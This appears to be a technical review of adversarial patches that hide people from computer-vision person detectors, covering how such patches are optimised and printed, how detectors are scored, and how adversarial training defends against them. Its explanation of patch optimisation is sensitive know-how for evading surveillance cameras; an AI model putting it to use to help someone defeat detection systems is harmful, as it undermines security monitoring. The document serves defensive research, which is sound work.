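# Adversarial training of person detectors against carried and worn patches, and its limits

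## How a patch hides a person from a detector

Surveillance systems and self-driving cars use person detectors, which are computer-vision models that draw boxes around the people in an image and give each box a confidence score. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a person could escape one of these detectors by holding a printed square of cardboard in front of their body. The print was an adversarial patch, a pattern that covers one region of an image and has pixels adjusted by an optimisation program to make a model make mistakes.

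One defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. For a person detector, the defender pastes patches onto people in the training photographs and keeps the boxes around those people as the labels. An attacker can respond by optimising a new patch against the retrained detector, so the value of the defence depends largely on how well the detector still finds people with the new patch. To judge that, a reader needs to know what a detector computes, how researchers score it and how an attacker finds a patch.

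### Boxes, scores and average precision

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the output of a detector $f$ on an image $x$ as a set of triples, $f(x)=\{(B_n, Y_n, c_n)\}_{n=1}^{N}$, where $B_n$ is the coordinates of a box, $Y_n$ is its label (such as "person") and $c_n$ is a confidence between 0 and 1.

A detector initially predicts many more boxes than there are people. YOLOv2, the detector in the 2019 attack, makes all its predictions in a single pass over the image, like the rest of the YOLO family. It divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five boxes per cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 845 candidates. Each candidate has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and a score for each class of object. Two filters usually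 follow. One discards boxes below a confidence threshold. The other, non-maximum suppression, keeps only the most confident box in each group of heavily overlapping boxes.

Researchers judge whether a surviving box correctly marks a person by measuring its overlap with the true box, which a human annotator has usually drawn. The standard measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, a predicted box of the same size that sits 20 pixels too far to the right shares 16,000 pixels with it. Together they cover 24,000, so the overlap is 0.67. At 40 pixels too far, the overlap falls to 12,000/28,000, or 0.43. With the common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as a detection and the second as a false alarm.

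Two quantities then describe the detector. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and costs precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test set contains four people and the detector returns five boxes, which we sort by confidence and judge at an overlap threshold of 0.5:

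| Confidence | Matches a person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each newly found person adds a strip to the area, 0.25 wide and as high as the precision at that point. No box matches the fourth person, who adds nothing, so AP is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69%.

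If the second person holds a patch that cuts the confidence of their box from 0.90 to 0.20, the box drops to the bottom of the list and AP falls to 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.57. A camera with an alarm threshold of 0.4 no longer reports this person, but the box still counts toward AP. A moderate fall in AP can therefore hide a complete failure to detect the person with the patch.

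AP figures from different papers are often not comparable. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an overlap threshold of 0.5. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) averages AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On this stricter measure, an ordinary YOLOv10 scores only 0.59 for people even when there is no patch. Thys and colleagues, and later Yan and colleagues, treat the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the ground truth. This makes the clean score 100% by definition and excludes from the test anyone the detector misses even without a patch.

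Many papers on attacks instead report an attack success rate, the share of test images in which the attack achieves its aim. This rate depends heavily on what counts as a miss. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, count a person as missed when no person box that remains after filtering matches the true box at an overlap of 0.5. The real-world test in *DisPatch* (2025) also requires the box to score above 0.9, so a person detected with confidence 0.85 counts as hidden. The overlap threshold can change the rate even more. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a plain white square had a success rate against YOLOv2 of 14% under the loosest of five overlap thresholds and 99% under the strictest.

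### How an attacker finds the pattern

Training a detector means showing it many images and adjusting its weights until its errors shrink. Patch optimisation uses the same method, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the patch.

Thys and colleagues start with a square of random pixels as the patch. Their program runs the detector on a collection of photographs to find the people, pastes the patch at a fixed position relative to each person's box, and runs the detector again on the altered photographs. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the scores of the people the detector still finds. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers those scores, and repeats the process with the next batch of photographs. Because the same patch has to work on every person in every photograph, the attacker ends up with a universal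 patch, which can be made without a photograph of the person who will hold it.

A patch that works only at one exact size and angle would fail in front of a camera. Before pasting it, the program therefore rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescales it, changes its brightness and contrast and adds noise, all at random. The optimiser lowers the average score over these variations, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Bayer and colleagues add random changes of perspective. In symbols close to those of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker looks for

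$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\text{obj}}\big(f(A(x,\delta,t))\big)\big]+\alpha L_{\text{nps}}(\delta)+\beta L_{\text{tv}}(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the patch, $t$ a random transformation, and $A(x,\delta,t)$ the photograph $x$ with the transformed patch on the people in it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third terms count; Thys and colleagues chose them by trial.

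The first term, which drives the attack, is the highest objectness score among all candidate boxes, $L_{\text{obj}}=\max(p_{\text{obj},1},\dots,p_{\text{obj},n})$. Xu and colleagues point out that when an attack eliminates one box, a neighbouring box that non-maximum suppression would have removed may survive in its place. Using the maximum as the loss addresses this because the attack then targets whichever box is now strongest. Newer detectors require small adjustments. For example, YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so Bayer and colleagues lower its confidence for the class "person" instead.

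The smoothness term, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}}(\delta)=\sum_{u,v}\Big[\big(\delta_{u+1,v}-\delta_{u,v}\big)^{2}+\big(\delta_{u,v+1}-\delta_{u,v}\big)^{2}\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $\delta_{u,v}$ is the pixel in row $u$ and column $v$ of the patch. The sum is small for a patch with gradual transitions and large for one that looks like static. The printability term measures how far each pixel $p$ lies from the nearest colour in a set $C$ that a printer can produce, $L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$. Both come from earlier work by Sharif and colleagues on spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain the need for them: printers and cameras handle fine, high-frequency detail badly and reproduce only some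 colours, so a patch that depends on either loses its effect outside the computer. Neither term helps to fool the detector. They narrow the search to patterns that could survive printing, and a purely digital test can do without them.

Most of the images in this research come from two datasets, INRIA Person and COCO. INRIA Person, which Dalal and Triggs published in 2005, is small and mostly shows full-length pedestrians. COCO is far larger and labels 80 classes of object, of which people are the most common. Thys and colleagues chose INRIA because COCO labels even a lone hand as a person, so a patch can't be placed consistently. Bayer and colleagues train and test the detector on COCO but optimise the patches on INRIA, and they warn that this mismatch may affect their results.

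### The 2019 attack on YOLOv2

Attacks on object detectors began somewhat before this work. *DPatch* (2018) describes a patch against YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, and other groups had made detectors misread stop signs. People differ in build, clothing and pose, while stop signs all look alike. Thys and colleagues believed theirs was the first attack of this kind on a class that varies this much.

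They compared three versions of the first loss term, which lowered the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. They then placed each patch on the people in the INRIA test images, using the same random transformations as before, and did the same with a square of random noise as a control. They measured recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4 to estimate how many of a surveillance system's alarms would still go off. The paper gives no overlap threshold for its AP figures.

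| On the person | AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Patch that lowers the class score | 82.1% | 77.6% |
| Patch that lowers the product | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Patch that lowers objectness | 25.5% | 26.5% |

The noise square is a neutral patch, meaning that it covers part of the body but has no optimised pattern. It lowered the detector's recall by 13 points. The best patch lowered recall by 74 points, so about 61 points of that drop come from the pattern and the rest from occlusion.

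The class-score patch did little better than noise. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as another class instead of missing them entirely. One of the patches that lowered the product of class score and objectness looked like a teddy bear, which is a COCO class, and the detector reported it as one. Such a patch also works less well against a detector whose training data contain no teddy bears. Objectness does not depend on the class, which probably explains why the objectness patch did better and why its loss became popular in later work.

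The researchers also printed a patch, about 40 by 40 centimetres, and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked "quite well" and that its position on the body mattered, as expected, since the optimisation always placed it at the centre of the person. They don't report how many frames or people they filmed, so the test shows that the attack can work through a camera but not how often it does.

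Detectors newer than YOLOv2 remain vulnerable to attacks of this type. Yan and colleagues found that a patch of the 2019 kind cut the AP of YOLOv9, a 2024 detector, to 15.8%, and that their own patch cut it to 7.0%. They measured AP over several overlap thresholds, and the score on clean images was 100% by construction. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% across a set of detectors that includes YOLOv13 and YOLO26, from 2025 and 2026, using a pattern that covers the whole outfit of a computer-rendered figure. In that setting, the small 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage, at least against YOLOv5.

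### Carried and worn patches, and what the attacker knows

A carried patch, like the cardboard square of 2019, stays flat, but a worn patch stretches and folds with the fabric, so researchers who study worn patches add simulated creases or bending to the random transformations. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces the attacks from single patches to printed T-shirts and then to textures that cover whole garments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such textures against defended detectors in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. The difference between carried and worn patches also matters to defenders, because training images with flat squares on them resemble carried patches more closely than worn ones.

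All of these are hiding attacks, which lower recall by making the detector miss a person who is present. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, which lowers precision. If a defender measured only hiding, a detector that reported people everywhere would score well. This is a good reason to score defences by AP, which also penalises false boxes.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the gradients and the filtering that follows. The optimisation above is white-box because it needs gradients. White-box access gives the attacker the best chance, though the damage varies widely between models. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, which ran 13 attack methods against 11 undefended detectors, the AP for people (overlap threshold 0.5) averaged 30.7%, ranging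 from 4.6% for DDETR, a transformer-based model, to 65.1% for YOLOv7.

An attacker with query access can submit images to the detector but sees only the boxes and scores it returns. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that works under this restriction. It makes small random changes to the patch and uses the resulting changes in the scores to estimate the direction of the gradient. It also chooses the patch's position and size. The paper reports near-complete suppression with a limited number of queries, but each patch was fitted to a single image, which is much easier than finding one patch that works on everyone.

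In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target model and optimises the patch on another model, hoping it will also work on the target. How often it does is uncertain. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, but the patches in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) significantly degraded detectors with other backbones (the part of the network that extracts image features), and patches trained on COCO images also worked on INRIA. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) compared many detectors and found that patches optimised on larger models transfer better than those optimised on smaller ones. More recently, a garment pattern that Wang and colleagues made for YOLOv8 succeeded against YOLO26 in 63.2% of cases. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some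 protection, but a defender would be unwise to rely on it, and a white-box test is more cautious.

### The defender's aim as a min-max problem

Bayer and colleagues describe the aim of adversarial training as a detector that performs well "even under worst-case patch overlays". For universal patches one can write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),t}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta}(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

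Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $y$ for the true boxes in image $x$, and $S$ for the set of patches the attacker can use, for instance all squares up to a certain size relative to the person. The loss $\ell$ is the detector's ordinary training loss, which grows with missed people, badly placed boxes and false alarms. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the patch that gives the highest average loss over people, scenes and viewing conditions. In the outer part, the defender picks the weights that make this highest average loss as small as possible. The attacker chooses second and knows the weights, so the formula describes a white-box attack on the finished detector.

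The idea comes from work on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues, who placed the maximum inside the average, so that the attacker chooses a new perturbation for each image. This is harder to defend against than one perturbation shared by all images, because the average of the worst-case losses is never smaller than the highest average loss a shared perturbation can cause. A detector that withstands every universal patch may therefore still fail against a patch made for one particular photograph.

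Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Patch optimisation approximates it, since lowering the scores of people raises $\ell$, but gradient search cannot guarantee that no stronger patch exists. The damage a tester measures is therefore a lower limit on the possible damage. The search is also slow. Bayer and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on one high-end graphics card to optimise a single patch against YOLOv10, which is far too long to repeat after every adjustment of the weights. The fastest alternative is to drop the maximum. The defender optimises some patches once, against the detector as it stands, and trains on that fixed set, so the patches $\delta$ are not re-optimised as training changes $\theta$.

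## Adding people with patches to the training images

Training on a fixed collection of patches changes the images but not the detector's loss function. The defender first collects patches, usually by running the attack of Thys and colleagues or a similar one against the current detector. During training, a program randomly picks some of the people in each photograph and pastes a patch inside the box that annotators drew around each of them. The label stays "person", and the box still surrounds the whole body, including the part under the patch.

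At first the detector gives many patched people a low score. Since the label marks a person there, the loss is high, and the next weight update raises the score for people with similar patches. The labels must come from the annotators or from the clean photograph, because if the current detector labeled the patched images, it would leave out the people whom the patch hides, and the new detector would learn to miss them too.

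In symbols, the defender solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\Phi,\,m,\,t}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta}(A_m(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the fixed collection of patches and $m$ records which people in the image get one. The maximum over all possible patches has given way to an average over the collected ones. With 160 patches in the collection, each appears in about one in 160 of the patched images, so a detector can fail badly on one of them and still have a low average loss.

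The training images must still include people without patches, or the detector could get worse at finding them. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, combined patched INRIA photographs with unpatched ones from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes of everyday objects. Bayer and colleagues instead gave each person a separate 25% chance of getting a patch. They added this as a single step in the standard YOLOv10 training script, right after the script loads an image and before any other processing, such as stitching several images into one. The script picks one patch per image, so everyone patched in that image carries the same pattern. They trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the COCO training images.

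### Composites and photographs

A pasted patch is a crude imitation of a printed one. It has no shadow or folds, no fingers hold its edges, and its lighting does not match the lighting on the person. Photographs of people carrying printed patches would avoid these problems, but researchers have collected them mainly for testing, and almost nobody seems to have trained a person detector on them.

*BadPatch* (2024) has one of the larger collections, 1,131 photographs of people in nine printed T-shirts. Collecting them took six months and 20 participants, and the researchers refined their attack several times during that period. They annotated both the people and the patches. They offer the set for developing and testing models that find patches, but report no training on it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) used 1,960 photographs of a person holding a printed patch, and another 1,960 without one,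 to evaluate a defence. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of patch in 540 frames, also for evaluation. The shirt test in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* used 360 photographs.

*APRICOT* (2019) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches that 20 volunteers placed in public spaces. The patches are appearing attacks, and nobody wears them. The dataset has no training portion because photographing enough material for one would cost too much. To train a model to find patches, the researchers instead pasted patches onto COCO images and kept the photographs for the test.

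Besides the cost, a photograph shows only one printed patch, and the attacker will optimise another once the detector has been retrained. The defender would then have to print the new patch and photograph people with it, whereas a program can paste it onto the 118,287 training images of COCO.

It is hard to say how much a detector loses by training on composites. *APRICOT* compared the same patches in composites and in photographs, and the difference depended on the size of the patch and on what counted as success. Patches made for Faster R-CNN made that detector report the intended object in 50% of composites but only 17% of photographs. However, the patches took up 5 to 25% of the image in the composites and about 2% in the photographs. Among patches below 10% of the image, the rates were 7% for composites and 15% for photographs. The detector still reported some false object at the patch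 more often in composites, at 80% against 41%. These patches were designed to make the detector report objects that weren't there, so the results may not apply to patches meant to hide people.

A flat square pasted into a training image is also closer to a printed poster than to a printed shirt. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* found that printed posters fooled the detector FCOS but that it was quite robust to printed shirts, possibly because shirts look more like the clothes in its training images.

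Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing errors and changes in lighting weaken attacks in the real world. This is a reasonable argument about testing, but a detector trained to cope with pasted patches may not cope with printed ones. There is little direct evidence on this question. Ji and colleagues show a few pictures from two scenes in which their defended detector finds a person with a printed patch on the chest, and Li and colleagues tested theirs on four videos of people in adversarial clothing. Both results are encouraging, but neither study compares a detector trained on images with pasted patches with one trained on photographs of printed ones.

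### Where to paste the patch

Most attacks place the patch at a fixed point relative to the person's box, usually the centre. Li and colleagues warn against doing the same in training, because the detector could then locate the box from the patch.

If the training program always pastes the patch in the middle of the person's box and makes it 0.8 times as wide as the person, a detector can work out most of the box from the patch. The two share a centre, and the patch's width divided by 0.8 is the box's width, so only the height is left to find. A detector that relied on this would do very well in training but go wrong when someone held the patch lower. For example, if a standing person's box were 300 pixels high, and the patch moved down by 110 pixels and the predicted box followed it, the predicted and true boxes would share 190 of the 410 pixels of height they cover together. Their overlap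 would be 0.46, which counts as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Both groups therefore vary the position. Bayer and colleagues choose a random point inside the box, and Li and colleagues draw the centre of the patch from a bell-shaped distribution around the centre of the box. A large patch has less room to move, however. Bayer and colleagues make the patch 0.75 to 0.9 times as wide as the shorter side of the box, or 90 to 108 pixels in the example. If the whole patch has to stay inside the box, it can move up and down by about 200 pixels but sideways by only 12 to 30. Its size also narrows down the person's width, since a patch 96 pixels wide can only belong to a person between 107 and 128 pixels wide. A smaller patch with a wider range of sizes would reveal less about the box. Neither paper compares fixed with random positions, so the leak is a plausible risk of unmeasured size.

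### How many people to patch, and what to do with the background

Bayer and colleagues give each person a 25% chance of getting a patch, and Li and colleagues give each person's bounding box a 50% chance. Each person's chance is independent, so the share of images without any patch depends on how many people are in them. Among images with four people, $0.75^4$ or 32% have no patch at a 25% chance, and 6% have none at a 50% chance.

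Bayer and colleagues explain that if the share is too low, the detector does not become robust, and if it is too high, the detector treats the patch as an essential part of a person and reports more false alarms. Li and colleagues chose 50% to preserve accuracy on objects without patches. These are sensible reasons to avoid the extremes, but neither paper reports results for other shares, so they don't show whether 25% or 50% works better.

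A lower share also does not fully solve the problem of false alarms. If the program pastes patches only on people, every patch in the training set is on a person, whether the share is 5% or 95%, so the detector can learn that a patch means a person. Lowering the share only reduces the number of examples of this pattern. A low share does prevent the opposite mistake, in which the detector comes to expect a patch and gives lower scores to people without one.

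The obvious remedy is to paste some patches on walls, roads and sky and give them no label. The detector then sees patches both with and without people, so a patch alone becomes a much weaker sign of a person. Bayer and colleagues do this only in their evaluation, where each image has a 50% chance of an extra patch at a random place, partly to penalise overfitting. Li and colleagues don't do it in training either, but they train on all 80 COCO classes and put patches on cars and dogs as well as people, so in their data a patch suggests an object of some kind rather than specifically a person. A defender who trains only on people lacks this protection and has more reason to add background patches.

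### How large to make the patch

Bayer and colleagues measure size by the shorter side of the box, while Li and colleagues use its diagonal, which is 323 pixels in the example. The table gives the resulting patches for the same person.

| Setting | Width of patch | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer and colleagues, training the detector (0.75–0.9 of shorter side) | 90–108 pixels | 22.5–32.4% |
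| Bayer and colleagues, optimising the patch (0.3–0.6 of shorter side) | 36–72 pixels | 3.6–14.4% |
| Bayer and colleagues, testing (0.5 of shorter side) | 60 pixels | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, FCOS and DN-DETR (0.2 of diagonal) | 65 pixels | 11.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN (0.28 of diagonal) | 91 pixels | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues alter only half of the area of each patch, so the last two rows overstate how much of the person disappears.

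The two rules diverge much further for other box shapes. With a box of width $w$ and height $h$, where $h \ge w$, a patch of $s$ times the shorter side covers $s^2 w/h$ of the box, and a patch of $\lambda$ times the diagonal covers $\lambda^2(w/h+h/w)$. For someone sitting or cut off by the edge of the image, whose box is square, the patch covers 56 to 81% of the box under the rule of Bayer and colleagues and 8% under the 0.2 rule of Li and colleagues. COCO has many such boxes, because it labels people even when only part of them is visible. The first rule therefore covers less of the standing pedestrian in the example than of many people in COCO.

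A patch that is too small gives the detector little to learn from, because it may barely change the scores. One that is too large hides the person, so the detector can match the label only by guessing from the surroundings or from the patch itself. Li and colleagues measured this effect by training Faster R-CNN with patches of three sizes and then attacking each version with a patch of the 2019 type. AP for people, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, was 78.3% when the training patches were 0.28 of the diagonal wide, 80.4% at 0.42 and 63.4% at 0.57. On the example person, the largest patch would be 183 pixels wide, 1.5 times as wide as the person.

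The table also shows that Bayer and colleagues' detector trains on patches at least 90 pixels wide on this person but is tested on a 60-pixel patch. The training patches are also not rotated or recoloured on their own, although the attacker's program does both while optimising them. Bayer and colleagues list the different size ranges among the reasons to treat their results with caution. A detector trained at the test size might do better, but perhaps only at that size. A defender who does not know how large the patches will be should train on a range that includes small ones.

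### How many patches, and how different

A detector that sees the same patch in every composite can learn just that patch. Using varied patches is supposed to make this harder, but the number of files in a collection is a poor measure of its variety. Ten patches from the same optimisation may be less useful for training than two optimised against different detectors.

The number of patches used in training varies widely between papers. Bayer and colleagues trained on one or three patches at a time, with or without those from earlier rounds, and found that too little diversity hurt the detectors trained only on the latest patches. Ji and colleagues used 160 patches. The dataset of Zheng and colleagues has 94 types of patch, drawn from all the attacks and detectors in their benchmark, and includes both plain squares and natural shapes such as dogs. They report that existing defences gained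 an average of 15.09 points of AP (at an overlap threshold of 0.5) when retrained on it.

That gain is good evidence for variety, though it comes mostly from defences that look for the patch and remove it. None of the defences Zheng and colleagues benchmarked is a person detector retrained with patches under the ordinary label "person". They split 94,000 images into 56,400 for training and 37,600 for testing. If each type of patch appears in 1,000 images, at least one type must appear in both sets, because 56,400 is not a multiple of 1,000. An even split would put 600 images of every type in training and 400 in the test. A test split that way mainly shows whether a model recognises familiar patches on unfamiliar people. They also report gains against attacks they left out of training, which is the more useful result for a defender.

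### Three rounds of retraining YOLOv2

Ji and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments with this kind of training on a person detector. They retrained detectors mainly to get a varied set of patches, reasoning that a detector hardened against one patch would force the attack to find a different one.

They began with YOLOv2 trained on Pascal VOC and attacked it with the method of Thys and colleagues, using the version that lowers the objectness score. They pasted the resulting patches at random on INRIA images, added these images to the VOC training set and retrained the detector. Then they attacked the retrained detector and used the new patches for the next retraining, for three rounds in all. Each retraining took four days on four graphics cards, and each patch took one day on one card. The paper doesn't report the share of people patched or whether later rounds kept the earlier patches.

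The table shows AP for people on INRIA images. The paper doesn't state an overlap threshold. The last two columns show results for each detector with a patch optimised against it.

| Detector | Clean AP | AP under white-box attack | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv2 | 88.03% | 33.93% | 54.1 |
| After round 1 | 86.44% | 58.62% | 27.8 |
| After round 2 | 87.45% | 56.38% | 31.1 |
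| After round 3 | 87.00% | 61.65% | 25.4 |

Retraining lowered the detector's score on clean images by only 0.6 to 1.6 points and roughly halved the damage from a white-box attack. Nearly all of the improvement under attack came from the first round, which added 24.7 points. The second round lowered the score slightly and the third raised it, for a combined gain of three points. Ji and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between attacks with different starting points, so both changes could be due to chance.

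Even the best of these detectors lost 25 points when tested against a new patch. Some of that loss comes from occlusion, but the experiment didn't include a neutral patch to measure how much. In the 2019 tests, a square of random noise lowered YOLOv2's AP by only 6 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies define the true boxes differently, but it suggests that most of the remaining loss comes from the pattern.

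### A separate class for patches

Ji and colleagues judged these gains too small to justify the computing they required and proposed Ad-YOLO, which treats the patch as another kind of object. With 20 classes, YOLOv2 outputs 25 numbers for each candidate box: four for position and size, one for objectness and one for each class. Ad-YOLO adds a 26th for the class "patch". The rest of the network is unchanged, and detection takes hardly any longer. In the training images, a person with a patch has two labeled boxes, one for the person and a smaller one for the patch. This works because YOLOv2 can report two overlapping objects.

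To train it, they built a dataset called Inria-Patch. They attacked the original detector and the three retrained ones five times each, starting from different random pixels, and saved ten snapshots of the patch at regular intervals during each of the 20 attacks. They used 160 of the 200 patches for training and held out the other 40.

Ad-YOLO's AP averaged over the VOC classes fell by 0.7 points, and it detected the held-out patches themselves with an AP of 83.9%. The results for people with old patches were as follows.

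| | Training patches | Held-out patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 79.70% | 78.63% |
| Test photographs | 78.70% | 77.82% |

Held-out patches lowered the detector's score by only about one point more than training patches did. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector generalises to unseen patches, but the held-out patches may have been similar to the training patches. They do not explain how they chose the 40. If they chose at random, the training set contained, on average, seven of the nine other snapshots from the same optimisation as each held-out patch, some from shortly before or after it. Even if they held out four complete attacks, the training set could still contain patches from other attacks on the same detectors, and they note that patches made for one detector differ relatively little. A fairer test would hold out every patch made for one of the four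 detectors, or use patches from another attack method.

In the main result, Ad-YOLO has an AP of 80.31% under a new white-box attack, far above the 61.65% of the best retrained detector. Its AP against held-out old patches is lower, at 77.82%. A white-box attacker can reuse an old patch, so AP under the strongest white-box attack can't be higher than AP against the old patches. Unless the two tests differed in some way the paper does not mention, the optimiser failed to find a patch as harmful as the old ones.

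The attack's loss function may explain this. The attack lowers objectness, and in Ad-YOLO a visible patch has high objectness of its own, so the optimiser has to hide the patch as well as the person. That is harder than hiding the person alone, which is all the attacker needs. An attacker who knew about the extra class could lower only the "person" scores and ignore any patch detections. Ji and colleagues did not try this adaptive attack, and Ad-YOLO scored lower when other groups retested it.

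It is also doubtful that Ad-YOLO avoids the repeated retraining of ordinary adversarial training, as they claim. They argue that the defender can prepare all the patches in parallel, but three quarters of the patches in Inria-Patch came from attacks on retrained detectors, which had to be trained first. The three retrainings took 48 card-days and the 20 attacks took another 20, before the 16 card-days for Ad-YOLO itself. Defenders can avoid the retraining and the attacks by reusing the finished patches, unless they need patches for a different detector.

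Recognising patches can still be useful. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that a model could detect older patches in aerial images almost perfectly. An operator could use a patch alert even when the detector misses the person. But detecting a patch does not show that the detector can find the person behind it, which only AP for people measures.

### What the detector may have learned

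If a retrained detector copes better with patches, it may have become better at finding people who are partly covered, for instance from their heads and legs. It may instead give less weight to features that many patches share, such as saturated colours and abrupt edges. Or it may have memorised the training patches and learned to report a person wherever one of those patches appears. All three explanations can be partly true, but they imply different protection against new patches. Tolerance of occlusion should help against any patch of similar size, while memorised patterns help only until the attacker makes a new patch.

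If retraining teaches a detector to tolerate occlusion, the detector should also do better with plain grey squares. Bayer and colleagues tested this with 11 shades of grey. Before retraining, the squares lowered AP (averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) from 0.59 to 0.52. In the series that trained on only the latest patch, AP with grey squares stayed at 0.52 through all five rounds. In the series that kept earlier patches, it rose to 0.54 after the first round. Both series had trained the same way up to that point, since there were no earlier patches to keep, so the difference of 0.02 may only be variation between training runs. The retrained detectors still did better than the original against patches made to fool the original. Better tolerance of occlusion therefore explains little of the improvement, at least for a detector already trained on many partly hidden people in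 COCO.

It is harder to tell whether a retrained detector has learned to discount patch-like features in general or has memorised particular patches. The results of Ji and colleagues are evidence against pure memorisation. If the first retrained detector had learned only the patches made for its predecessor, a new patch should have brought its AP back down to about 34%, but the AP fell only to 58.6%. This reasoning assumes that the optimiser worked equally well against both detectors. The odd result for Ad-YOLO shows that the same attack, run in the same way, can fall short on a changed detector, so part of the 25-point difference may be due to a failure of the optimiser.

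The published figures also don't show how much the detectors use a patch as a sign of a person. Bayer and colleagues put patches on the background in their tests, but they report a single AP that combines missed people with false boxes. Counting the "person" boxes that land on background patches, before and after retraining, would measure this directly.

As a control, the *APRICOT* researchers trained two models on patches of Gaussian noise, alongside those trained on adversarial patches, to see whether a model learns the attack pattern or only superficial features such as shape and colour. A similar test for person detectors would involve retraining one copy of a detector with optimised patches and another with noise patches of the same size, number and placement, then attacking both. Any advantage of the first copy would have to come from the patterns. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Bayer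 and colleagues trained a copy on noise patches, so their results cannot show how much of the protection depends on using adversarial ones.

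## Generating patches while the detector trains

The most effective patch depends on the detector's weights, which change at every training step. A detector trained on a fixed collection of patches may soon learn to detect people despite every patch in it, while patches outside the collection would still hide people. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) warns that a model easily overfits to patches that stay fixed or rarely change.

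Ideally, the training program would find the worst patch again after each weight update. With batches of 16 images, one epoch on COCO takes about 7,400 updates. Bayer and colleagues needed hours for one patch, and at that speed the searches would take almost three years per epoch.

One compromise is to renew the collection of patches now and then, as Ji and colleagues did between retrainings. *IPG* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to generate large collections of patches for training, with variation in location, angle and brightness. This could make frequent renewal practical, but the patches would still become outdated between renewals as the detector's weights change. The alternative is to adjust the patches at every training step, with only a brief search each time.

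### The inner and outer loops

This kind of training has two nested loops. The inner loop changes the patch while the weights stay fixed, and the outer loop changes the weights while the patch stays fixed. For each batch of images, the program goes through these steps:

1. It pastes a starting patch, often just random pixels, onto some of the people.
2. It runs the detector on the batch (a forward pass) and computes the loss against the true boxes.
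3. It works back through the network (a backward pass) to find how each pixel of the patch affects the loss.
4. It shifts each pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss and clips any value outside the allowed range.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has changed the patch $K$ times.
6. It runs one more forward and backward pass with the finished patch, this time to find how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

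In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\Pi_S\Big[\delta^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_{\theta}(A(x,\delta^{(k)},t)),y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, and $\Pi_S$ clips the patch to the allowed range. The method is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD.

Each change to the patch takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so $K$ inner steps multiply the computation needed for training by roughly $K+1$. Five steps multiply it by six, and the 200 steps that Li and colleagues use in one of their test attacks would multiply it by 201. Metzen and colleagues needed 11 hours on one graphics card to train a small image classifier in the ordinary way and about two days with five inner steps.

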